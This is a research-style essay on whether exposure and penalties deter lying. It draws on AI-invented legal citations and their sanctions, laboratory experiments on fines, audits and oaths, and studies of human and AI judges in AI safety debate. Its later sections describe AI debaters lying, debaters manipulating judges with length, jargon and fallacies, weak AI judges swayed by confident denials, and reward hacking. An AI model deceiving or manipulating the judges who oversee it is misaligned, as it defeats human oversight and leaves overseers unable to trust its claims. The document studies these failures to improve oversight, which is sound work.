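Opposing lawyers do not always check each other's citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the judges, while preparing for the hearing, found at least three apparently fictitious cases in one side's brief. Justice Hector LaSalle asked the other side's lawyer why they had not raised the problem. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the court in a Delaware federal case also discovered the fake citations itself.

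Checking a citation is easy with a subscription to a commercial legal database, but harder without one. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find errors planted in excerpts from real briefs. An agent using GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but its combined accuracy score implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct.

Some of those false alarms arose because the free database CourtListener lacks many real cases. Of 132 real citations missing from the database, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as suspect and GPT-5 flagged 25%. In Canada, where a free database covers nearly all recent judgments, one tribunal said a simple search is enough to verify a case.

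Nobody knows how many invented citations go unnoticed. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* calculates one documented incident for every 41,000 American cases filed since the start of 2023. This is not the rate at which invented citations are caught, because the total includes cases where nobody used AI. Clio, a software company, expects the true number of incidents to be higher.

### What exposure costs the lawyer

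Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers. Of these, 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. Some of the rest were only warnings. In several leading cases, the penalty depended partly on how the lawyer behaved after someone spotted the fake citations.

| Case | Conduct after the error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Noticed before the hearing but kept quiet, then falsely blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served |
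| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | Deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims resting on them | $110,204, including legal fees |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Was not forthcoming with the court | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Asked to correct the brief without disclosing AI use | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |

In both *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges wrote that candour might have led to a lighter sanction. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that concealment, delay and shifting the blame often influenced the penalty. A discount for prompt confession works somewhat like Rule 11's safe harbor. It reduces the penalty for the original carelessness, but gives the lawyer a reason not to lie about the error.

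Other penalties vary more. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions. In Canada, one lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, the highest figure there according to an expert cited in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

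A sanction can also affect a lawyer's later work. AEI reports that a Massachusetts judge refused to let the Florida lawyer T. Michael Morgan appear in a case because a Wyoming court had sanctioned him in 2025 for eight invented cases.

A client's case often survives the exposure of the lawyer's fake citations. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers caught with them sometimes still win because they are right on the merits. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes one case in which a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion.

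According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the Nebraska Supreme Court struck two fictitious cases from a criminal appeal brief in *State v. Smith* on 4 December 2026. It also struck the arguments that relied on them and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. She denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief and could not explain where the cases came from. The court did not need to determine their origin, because a lawyer must verify citations whatever their source.

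### Whether the sanctions deter

Some judges have concluded that ordinary penalties do not work. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), three lawyers defending a former head of Alabama's prison system were responsible for motions containing citations that ChatGPT had invented. The prisoner's lawyers exposed the invented citations. Judge Anna Manasco wrote that if fines and public embarrassment deterred lawyers, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She publicly reprimanded the three, removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar, and ordered them to show her decision to their other clients, opposing lawyers and judges.

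In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the English High Court likewise warned that guidance alone was insufficient. A junior barrister had cited five fake cases in a claim about housing for a homeless man. The council's lawyers could not find the cases and asked for copies, but the law centre instructing the barrister treated the errors as minor. The court held that contempt proceedings were justified whether she had deliberately included fake citations or had used AI despite denying it. It chose not to start them, partly because she was so inexperienced, and referred her to her regulator. It also warned that deliberately deceiving a court with false material could be a crime punishable by life imprisonment.

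A weakness in Judge Manasco's reasoning is that the only cases available to cite are those where deterrence failed. A lawyer who read about *Mata* and then checked every citation does not appear in any database. Fake citations can also increase despite deterrence if more people use AI. For example, if AI-drafted filings rose from 10,000 to 100,000 while fear of sanctions cut the share with fake cases from 2% to 1%, the number with fake cases would still rise from 200 to 1,000.

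AI use has grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Publicity about invented citations has presumably also led more opponents and judges to look for them, which would raise the count even if lawyers made no more errors.

Most of the people involved may know little about the sanctions, and professional penalties cannot directly deter those who have no law licence. Vaquill found that 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves. In Britain, such people accounted for 64% of the 100 confirmed or suspected incidents that the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) counted in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Lee warns that an entry does not establish AI use or dishonesty.

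Carelessness seems much more common than deceit among lawyers as well. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. These lawyers often had heavy caseloads and little support. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) notes that lawyers in the early cases repeatedly said they had not known that AI could invent information.

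A lawyer caught lying would have good reason to say the same thing. But an invented case is so easy to expose that a deliberate liar would do better to misdescribe a real one.

If most of the invented citations are errors, they are better evidence of whether penalties make lawyers check their work than of whether penalties deter lying. Fines alone may not be enough to prevent these errors. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of free ChatGPT models, from late 2023 to late 2025, to draft legal documents. The best, from 2024, invented or misidentified 1.23% of the cases it cited, while the newer GPT-5.1 did so for 6.57%. If errors occur independently, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one at the lower rate and a 74% chance at the higher.

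Suppose checking those 20 citations takes $600 of a lawyer's time, and half of the briefs with fakes lead to the median fine of $3,000. At the higher error rate, a lawyer who skipped the check would expect to pay about $1,100 in fines, so checking would be worthwhile. At the lower rate, the expected fine would be only about $330. Better AI tools could therefore give lawyers less reason to check, and the possible damage to their reputation would then have to provide the rest of the incentive.

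Repeat offenders are more direct evidence that exposure can fail to change behaviour. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers involved in more than one case, including one with four in 30 days, though some of those filings may have come before the first warning. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a clearer example, *LeTennier*, in which a lawyer's appeal papers contained 23 fake citations, many filed after someone had alerted the lawyer to the problem. Masnick (2026) reports that another group of lawyers, caught citing fake cases, filed a corrected brief that cited more fake cases.

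Fewer fake cases would not necessarily mean more accurate briefs. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained of fabricated quotations and invented legal claims. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the other side's lawyer filed a correction the next day that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases.

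## Experiments on how people lie when detection and penalties vary

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a sanction, which court records can't. Researchers know who lied and can change the fine or the chance of detection while keeping everything else the same.

### Fines and the chance of an audit

Laske, Saccardo and Gneezy varied the detection and punishment of lies in an experiment for *Do Fines Deter Unethical Behavior?* (2018). Laske reports the experiment in full in *Essays in Behavorial and Experimental Economics*. An online participant, the sender, saw the roll of a ten-sided die and sent a message to another participant, the receiver, saying what number came up. The receiver then guessed the number. The sender started with $10 and gained $5 if the guess was right but $15 if it was wrong, so a lie that the receiver believed was worth an extra $10. Receivers did not know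 that the sender gained more from a wrong guess, and 65% of them followed the message.

Most senders also faced a 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% chance of an audit, and a liar caught by the audit lost either half or all of the money. Each of the 1,360 senders saw one combination and decided once.

Without audits, 52% of participants lied. The share fell to 33% when liars risked losing half their money and to about 23% when they risked losing all of it. The chance of an audit made little difference. With the larger fine, 25% lied when the chance was 5%, and 23% lied when it was 50%.

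These senders did not weigh costs against benefits as Becker's model assumes. If the receiver believes the message, honesty earns the sender $15. With the larger fine, a lie earns $25 if it isn't audited and nothing if it is, so lying pays more than honesty only if the chance of an audit is below 40%. On average, a lie earned $8.75 more than honesty when that chance was 5% and $2.50 less when it was 50%, yet almost the same share of senders lied. The weakest threat, a 5% chance of losing half the money, cut lying from 52% to 32%, although it lowered the average return on a lie by only about 63 cents. People seem to have reacted first to hearing that someone might check, and then to the size of the fine.

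Laske suspected that people cannot tell whether a single percentage is large or small, and two further versions of the experiment support this. In one, 191 senders saw all four chances of being audited together and chose a message for each. In the other, 929 senders played 20 rounds with the same chance of being audited and learned after each round whether they had been.

| How senders met the chance of an audit | Fine | Lied at 5% | Lied at 50% |
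|---|---|---|---|
| One chance, one decision | Half | 32% | 34% |
| One chance, one decision | All | 25% | 23% |
| All four chances together | Half | 44% | 18% |
| All four chances together | All | 20% | 3% |
| One chance, rounds 2 to 20 | Half | 30% | 19% |
| One chance, rounds 2 to 20 | All | 16% | 12% |

In the first of the 20 rounds, the chance of an audit again made no difference to lying. The size of the fine affected lying in every version, and it had a larger effect than the chance of an audit when the two were compared directly. Among people who decided once, 23% lied when they faced a 25% chance of losing everything, and 34% lied when they faced a 50% chance of losing half, although both reduce the average value of a lie equally.

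A witness who testifies only once resembles the senders who saw a single figure, while an AI debater in training is closer to those who played 20 rounds, because it argues many times and each verdict affects how it argues next. The chance of exposure should therefore affect the debater more than Laske's main result suggests.

The stakes were small. The researchers paid only one participant in 20, so a successful lie was worth 50 cents on average.

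Earlier experiments reviewed by Laske, most of them on tax evasion or theft, had mixed results on whether the chance of being caught or the size of the penalty matters more. In a 1987 experiment with 46 people, Paul Webley found that the chance of an audit affected how much income they declared, but the fine did not. In a 2012 experiment with 139 people, Lana Friesen found that fines had the stronger effect. In an experiment by Menusch Khadjavi with 408 people, a small chance of a heavy fine and a large chance of a light one deterred people equally well. Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch and Christina Strassmair found that small fines could even increase theft. Nearly all of these experiments let people compare several chances or repeat the decision, which probably explains why the chance mattered more often than it did in Laske's one-off experiment.

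Vague fines may deter lying more than precise ones. In *The Framing of Information and Effective Enforcement Mechanisms* (2020), participants reported the number on a card and earned more for higher numbers, knowing there was a 20% chance of being checked. Telling them only the minimum or maximum fine reduced lying more than telling them exactly how likely each fine was, and giving the minimum reduced it most. However, Laske also tested vague fines and found no extra effect.

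In all these experiments, the fine followed automatically once an audit found a lie. When a person decides whether to punish, a heavier fine can weaken deterrence. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) presents a model in which punishers who are unsure of someone's guilt become less willing to punish as the fine rises. A debate judge who is unsure whether a debater lied might also hesitate to make them lose the whole round.

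### Rival experts and mock jurors

An audit by the experimenter is also a poor substitute for an opponent who argues back. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, came closer to a trial. They gave students two-option maths problems, with 60 seconds for each. Before each problem, two randomly chosen students learned the correct answer and acted as experts, telling the others, who acted as jurors, which answer to choose. Jurors gained 50 cents for each correct answer and lost 50 cents for each wrong one. One expert gained 50 cents for every juror who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every juror who did not. The other expert's pay worked the opposite way. The jurors knew that the experts had opposing interests, but not which expert gained when jurors answered correctly.

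The researchers then changed the rules. In some rounds, an expert who lied lost $15, $5 or $1. In others, the researchers verified all or half of the statements and replaced any false one with the correct answer before the jurors heard it. The jurors never learned that an expert had lied, so this verification blocked lies without exposing the liars. Another version added a $1 or $2 penalty for lies caught this way. In the last version, the experts could give reasons and reply to each other up to three times.

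Boudreau and McCubbins had already published the overall results, from 324 participants, in 2008. The table gives changes in percentage points. The baseline for experts is experts who had a rival but faced no other rule, and the baseline for jurors is people who heard no expert.

| Rule | Experts telling the truth | Jurors answering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Rival only | – | +14* |
| $15 penalty | +44 | +56 |
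| $1 penalty | +41 | +51 |
| All statements verified, no penalty | +22* | +54 |
| Half verified, no penalty | +5* | +23 |
| Half verified, $1 penalty if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Exchange of reasons | −11* | +44 |

\* Not statistically significant.

The misleading expert gained $1 for each juror persuaded to switch from the right answer to the wrong one, so a lie could earn up to $11 from the 11 jurors. The $15 penalty exceeded that maximum, while the $1 penalty was less than the gain from fooling two or more jurors. Even so, the $1 penalty worked about as well as the $15 one. This conflicts with Laske's experiment, in which senders did respond to the size of the fine. With only 492 expert statements spread over all the rules, Boudreau and McCubbins may have missed a modest difference.

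Verification without a penalty did not significantly increase honesty. An expert whose lies never reached the jurors neither gained nor lost anything by lying.

Of these rules, the exchange of reasons is the most like an AI debate, and it did not make anyone more honest. The expert who gained from wrong answers lied every time, even when a rival who knew the truth could reply. Telling the truth would only have helped the other side, and the only penalty for a refuted lie was that the jurors did not believe it. This was in effect an assigned-side debate without the caught-lie rule. The jurors still did much better than people without experts, so refutation can protect a judge from lies even when it does not deter lying.

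Reading the experts' exchange protected jurors mainly on easy problems. On hard ones, which fewer than half of the unaided students solved, jurors who read the exchange earned about 12 cents a problem, compared with 13 cents for those who heard only the experts' answers and 2 cents for those who heard no expert. With a $1 penalty for lying, jurors earned 36 cents. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the arguments about hard problems were too difficult to follow or turned into accusations of lying. The result for hard problems is more relevant to AI debate, where judges are supposed to face questions they could not answer alone.

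The penalties also helped weaker students catch up. With a rival but no other rule, jurors whose maths scores were below the group's average earned 7 cents a problem, while the others earned 19 cents. Under the $15 penalty, the weaker jurors earned 35 cents and the others earned 36 cents.

The researchers inferred trust from the jurors' answers. Without a penalty, jurors were 37 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when both experts had told the truth. Jurors apparently assumed that experts who agreed were honest. That assumption was nearly always right, since both experts lied on the same problem only twice. Agreement had a similar effect under the $15 penalty.

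No group heard a single expert without a rival, so the experiment cannot show what the rival added. Boudreau (2007), in *Jurors are competent cue-takers*, similarly concluded that penalties help jurors who lack legal knowledge make reasoned choices. But in the 2008 and 2009 papers, the experimenter knew the right answer, penalised every lie the rule covered and never punished an honest expert. Jurors could therefore safely trust an expert who faced the $15 penalty, which they could not do in a real trial, where a lying expert may expect to escape punishment.

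Opposing experts can also damage trust in honest ones. Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, describes experiments in which an opposing expert criticised flawed research. Jurors became more sceptical of expert evidence in general but no better at telling good research from bad. Cross-examination didn't seem to help them spot the flaws either.

### Oaths without a larger penalty

Witnesses swear an oath as well as risking punishment, and the oath may have a separate effect. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling under Oath* (2019), using a die game similar to Laske's but without audits or fines. Before some sessions, a member of staff invited each sender to sign a promise "to swear upon my honor" to tell the truth throughout. About 96% signed, though they were free to refuse and did not yet know what the experiment was about.

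Each of the 240 senders faced four choices. In one, a lie gained the sender a little and cost the receiver five times as much. When the instructions described the false message neutrally, 42% of senders told this lie without an oath and 37% with one, a difference too small to be reliable. When the instructions called it a lie, 35% told it without an oath and 17% with one. Across all four choices in this version, 14 of 60 senders never lied without an oath, compared with 32 of 60 with one.

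The oath did not change how much participants could earn by lying, so fear of exposure cannot explain the difference. Some of the honesty that courts attribute to the threat of perjury charges may therefore come from the oath itself. Under the neutral instructions, people who lied after signing took longer to decide, typically 37 seconds compared with 31. Jacquemet and colleagues take this as a sign that participants knew they were lying but thought the game allowed it. Many participants in other laboratory studies may think the same, which would make lying more common there than in court.

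Later results are mixed. *Does the oath enhance truth-telling in eyewitness testimony?* (Jacquemet, Launay and colleagues, 2026) found that eyewitnesses with a financial incentive to lie deceived significantly less under oath. *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) found in a pair of tax experiments that an oath reduced the number of people who lied partially but left the number of chronic liars unchanged. The title of a 2024 paper by Tobias Cagala and colleagues states that "commitment requests do not affect truth-telling".

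The largest test of honesty oaths suggests that their wording matters. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 oaths in an online tax game with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Ten of the oaths improved tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no significant benefit. An oath can work on a person who wants to be honest, but there is no reason to expect the same effect on an AI debater trained only to win.

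### Demeanour and contrary evidence

The experimenters in these studies could catch every lie they checked because they had seen the die or knew the answer. A judge or juror without such knowledge may look for signs of lying in how a witness speaks and behaves. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments on how well people detect lies this way, covering more than 24,000 people. Participants who watched or listened to strangers without special aids told lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

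People mistook 39% of true statements for lies. If a debate judge applied the caught-lie rule from demeanour alone, honest debaters would lose 39% of their rounds for lies they had not told, and liars would lose 47% of theirs. Because these rates differ by only eight percentage points, under the formula that Rizzolli and Stanca use, a fine would have to exceed 12.5 times the gain from a lie to deter it.

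Newer studies find that unaided judgement is about as accurate as in the earlier work. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues reported nine experiments in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (2023), in which people relying on intuition did no better than chance. They did better when told to judge a statement only by how detailed it was. In a 2024 study by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues, a language model trained to classify short written statements as true or false was right about two thirds of the time. Neither method would be safe in AI debate, because a debater could easily invent detail, and training against a judge who rewarded detail would encourage it to do so.

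Demeanour is a poor guide to whether someone is lying, because honest people can be nervous and practised liars can be calm. Contrary evidence is a better guide because it bears on the statement itself. In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked 202 students to recall a lie they had discovered. Most had relied on information from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and the discovery often came days or months after the lie.

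Interviewers also judge suspects more accurately when they have evidence and use it well. In a 2006 experiment by Maria Hartwig and colleagues, police trainees who knew the evidence against each suspect questioned people who had or had not committed a mock theft. Those trained to hold the evidence back until the suspect had given an account judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the untrained. A guilty suspect who does not know what evidence the interviewer has is likely to contradict it, much as Qualcomm's witness gave Broadcom's lawyer an opening to ask about the emails. Interviewers cannot use this technique when no evidence exists, as with the manager's private conversation.

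### Crime outside the laboratory

Field research on crime suggests the opposite of Laske's one-off experiment. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in several reviews, including *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. He meant mainly the chance of capture, which a visible police presence can raise, and not the chance of prison after an arrest. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters people.

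Laske describes a similar pattern in the wider literature, where more police usually means less crime and harsher sentences have smaller effects. But governments don't hire police or change sentences at random, and researchers have to estimate the chance of capture from past data, so cause and effect are harder to separate than in a laboratory.

Differences between the settings help reconcile the two sets of findings. A potential offender can see a police officer on the corner, while a 25% chance on a screen is abstract. Laske's larger fine took all of a participant's money at once, whereas the last years of a long sentence are far in the future. The chance of an audit also began to matter once her participants had experienced audits. For perjury, Nagin's conclusion suggests that a longer maximum sentence would add little deterrence.

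More frequent exposure should deter witnesses only if they notice it. Laske's participants knew the exact chance of an audit and, in the repeated version, learned every time whether one had happened. A witness has to guess how likely the other side is to find the contrary evidence, and usually has far more at stake than a few dollars. If nobody challenges the lie, the witness may never find out whether anyone checked.

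## Experiments on whether judges recognise and punish exposed lies

If an AI debater lies and its opponent objects, the judge has to decide whom to believe, usually without access to the answer. The most detailed evidence on how judges do this comes from Michael and colleagues, who had people debate the plots of stories the judge had not read.

### Debates about a hidden story

Nineteen people took part in 2023, most as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning. They debated questions about old science-fiction stories. The researchers chose questions that most readers had answered incorrectly after 45 seconds with the story but everyone had answered correctly with unlimited time.

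In each round, each debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a debater could describe the story falsely or quote it selectively but could not invent a highlighted line. The judge saw the statements only after both debaters had finished, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay would have been a clue.

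After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancy sessions, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancy.

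The benefit of an opponent is clearer in cases where someone defended a wrong answer. Dishonest consultants, who argued unopposed, fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 16% for dishonest debaters.

One question was about a Russian spy who sells weapons to two Cubans so he can use them as scapegoats. In the debate, the honest side quoted a line in which the spy leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge ended 99% sure of the right answer. In the consultancy, the judge asked a dishonest consultant for evidence against the consultant's answer. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but not the planted invoice. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding something but was still 60% sure of the wrong answer.

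When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so having an opponent made no clear difference. The AI debaters repeated quotations and rarely engaged with each other's arguments. Judges were right more often when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%), perhaps because it lied so badly that judges caught it and could infer the right answer. These results are from 2023, and current models argue far better.

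The scoring also discouraged lying. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer, which is −1 for a probability of 50% and about −6.6 for 1%. Suppose that this probability would be 20% if the debater argued honestly, 60% after an unexposed lie and 1% after an exposed one. A debater trying to maximise the average probability would gain by lying if the chance of exposure was below 68%. A debater trying to maximise the average logarithmic score would gain only if it was below 27%. However, the scores affected only positions on a leaderboard.

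### How judges treated a caught lie

Judges typically ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, even though the researchers had relaxed the caught-lie rule and asked judges only to identify the answer the question's author had marked as correct. Participants met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong, which may have helped this norm develop. Judges who never met the debaters might be more lenient.

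Michael and colleagues report what went wrong in the debates that ended with the wrong verdict, but not how many lies debaters exposed or how many of those lies led to a loss. Their percentages imply 24 wrong verdicts, and a single debate could have several problems. The last column relates each problem to the steps of exposure.

| Problem | Share of wrong verdicts | Effect on exposure |
|---|---|---|
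| Honest debater did not use important evidence | 46% | Lie not shown to be false |
| Judge missed a clear honest argument | 38% | Lie not recognised |
| Dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition | 29% | Lie not recognised |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | No chance to reply |
| Judge stopped straight after changing sides | 8% | No chance to reply |
| Honest debater said something false and was exposed | 8% | Penalty fell on the honest side |

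Judges stopped early although the scoring favoured continuing. The penalty for an extra round was so small that a judge who was 90% sure would have gained by continuing if it raised their confidence to 92%. The researchers suggest requiring at least one more round after the first and after any change of mind. That would give the honest debater time to refute a lie and to repeat an argument that the judge had missed.

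The last row covers only two debates, but it matters for the caught-lie rule. Some honest debaters had misread the story. But in at least one debate, the honest debater lied on purpose because they thought it was the best way to win, and the judge voted for the wrong answer. English juries hear a warning about such lies. Dishonest debaters also sometimes persuaded the judge that the honest side had lied when it had not.

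Leniency could lead a judge to the answer marked as correct. In a debate about the specialties of two doctors, one debater defended "unknown" and said that the doctors split their tasks equally. The opponent called this a lie and quoted one doctor telling the other, "This is a medical case and it's all yours." The judge still favoured "unknown", at 60%, because the opponent had too little evidence for the alternative answer, "blood" and "brain". "Unknown" was marked as correct, although the specialties in the story are medicine and surgery. If the judge had accepted the accusation and applied the caught-lie rule, the verdict would have gone against the answer key.

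When judges were at least 95% sure of an answer, they were right only 88% of the time, so their confidence was not a safe basis for deciding when to apply such a rule.

### Making a debater commit early

Both debaters in the story experiment wrote their opening statements at the same time, partly so that the dishonest debater had to commit to an account before seeing the honest one.

An early commitment also helped in Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. Making the liar name a digit first raised the honest side's win rate from 74.4% to 88.9% when the judge saw six pixels. The gain was larger when the judge saw only four, with the rate rising from 59.7% to 85.2%. Without a commitment, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could change which digit it argued for as pixels appeared.

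The liar's remaining wins mostly involved a few pairs of digits, such as a 5 passed off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. To prove that a 5 was not an 8, the honest debater had to show a blank space where an 8 has a line, but debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. A debater with the right answer can still lose if the judge accepts only evidence of what is present.

Since every pixel was genuine, this experiment did not test whether the judge would punish a lie.

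### AI judges that check and AI judges that trust

AI models will probably judge most debates used in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a weaker AI judge benefits from hearing a critic. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

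Nobody had to defend an answer they thought was wrong, so most of the wrong solutions were presumably errors rather than lies. The experiment therefore tests whether a judge can recognise a falsehood when another model points it out. The judge could also see the whole problem, unlike the judges who could not see the stories.

The researchers scored judges on a 100-point scale that gave equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions. They also reviewed judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the solution for itself.

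| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

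In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often after a critic had spoken, tending instead to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony.

The experiment had only five pairings, and each met both conditions or neither, so it cannot separate the effects of the two. The successful pairings were also the most capable, and the first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The drop in checking is still a concern for debate, because an opponent's objection may lead a weak judge to stop examining a claim when it is supposed to make the judge examine it more closely.

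Where debate helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as they did without it. In these tasks, one good objection that the judge could verify was as useful as a full debate. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and letting the proposer and the critic rebut each other left between 94% and 99% of verdicts unchanged.

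A judge who cannot verify a claim could give it no weight. The judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is told that a debater may cite mathematical results that do not exist, and must mark a solution wrong if it relies on an advanced result without proving it. This removes the advantage of inventing a theorem, but an honest debater who cites a real one without proving it also loses.

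### Manipulation that the opponent leaves unanswered

A judge who can spot a falsehood may still be swayed by how a debater presents true facts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The debaters were told not to invent facts, so the study tested misleading argument rather than lying.

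The researchers started with one ordinary debate for each of four stories. They rewrote one side's arguments in four ways, adding length, jargon, logical fallacies or heavy emphasis on whatever the judge had heard first. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. Each participant judged one debate.

On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. If the two sides had otherwise been equal, the altered side would have won nearly 59% of the time. Each of the four methods seemed to help by 7 to 11 points, but none had a statistically significant effect by itself.

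Two features of the design probably made the effect larger than it would be in a live debate. The researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and moved none away. They also left the opponent's statements unchanged, so the result shows how well people resist added fallacies and padding when the opponent never points them out.

Only 88 participants, about 30% of those who read an altered debate, correctly identified the altered side when asked afterwards. They had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other participants. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but people who disagreed with an argument may have been more inclined to call it biased. If noticing protects people, an opponent who points out the manipulation should reduce its effect. A version of the experiment with live replies could test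 this.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two different ones, and part of the difference could come from how hard the stories were.

People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. This fits the findings on lie detection, where contrary evidence revealed lies better than a speaker's manner did.

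### Judges who begin with a false belief

In the story experiment, judges had no opinion about the answer before the debate. A judge who already believes a falsehood may be less willing to accept that an opponent has refuted it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this with 507 human participants and several AI models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, which some people wrongly believe never existed. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

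The researchers recorded judges' prior beliefs and made sure that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Before the debate, 41.3% of human judges chose the right answer to the specific question, and afterwards 57.6% did. Accuracy did not improve with a single adviser, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is only a little better than guessing and far below the 84% in the story experiment. Judges in that experiment could rely on verified quotations and question the debaters. In the science debates, when one debater called a claim false and the other insisted it was true, judges had little basis for deciding except which debater sounded more plausible.

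Combining the votes of several human judges, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Having judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

The results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows how often the judges were right when the researchers had not instructed them to hold a particular belief.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
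| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5%* |

\* Statistically significant change.

Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. The result for Gemma-3-4B, a small model, is more worrying. It started with some knowledge of the subject, but after a debate between two much stronger models, it did no better than chance. A judge like this could not reliably enforce the caught-lie rule, because a confident denial might persuade it as easily as a sound refutation.

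The researchers also told some AI judges to hold a false belief. Under this instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%.

Adding more judges did not solve the problem when they were all copies of one model. In panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 judges, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it during discussion 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Mixed panels may therefore be better at recognising a refuted lie, although they do not help a debater refute it.

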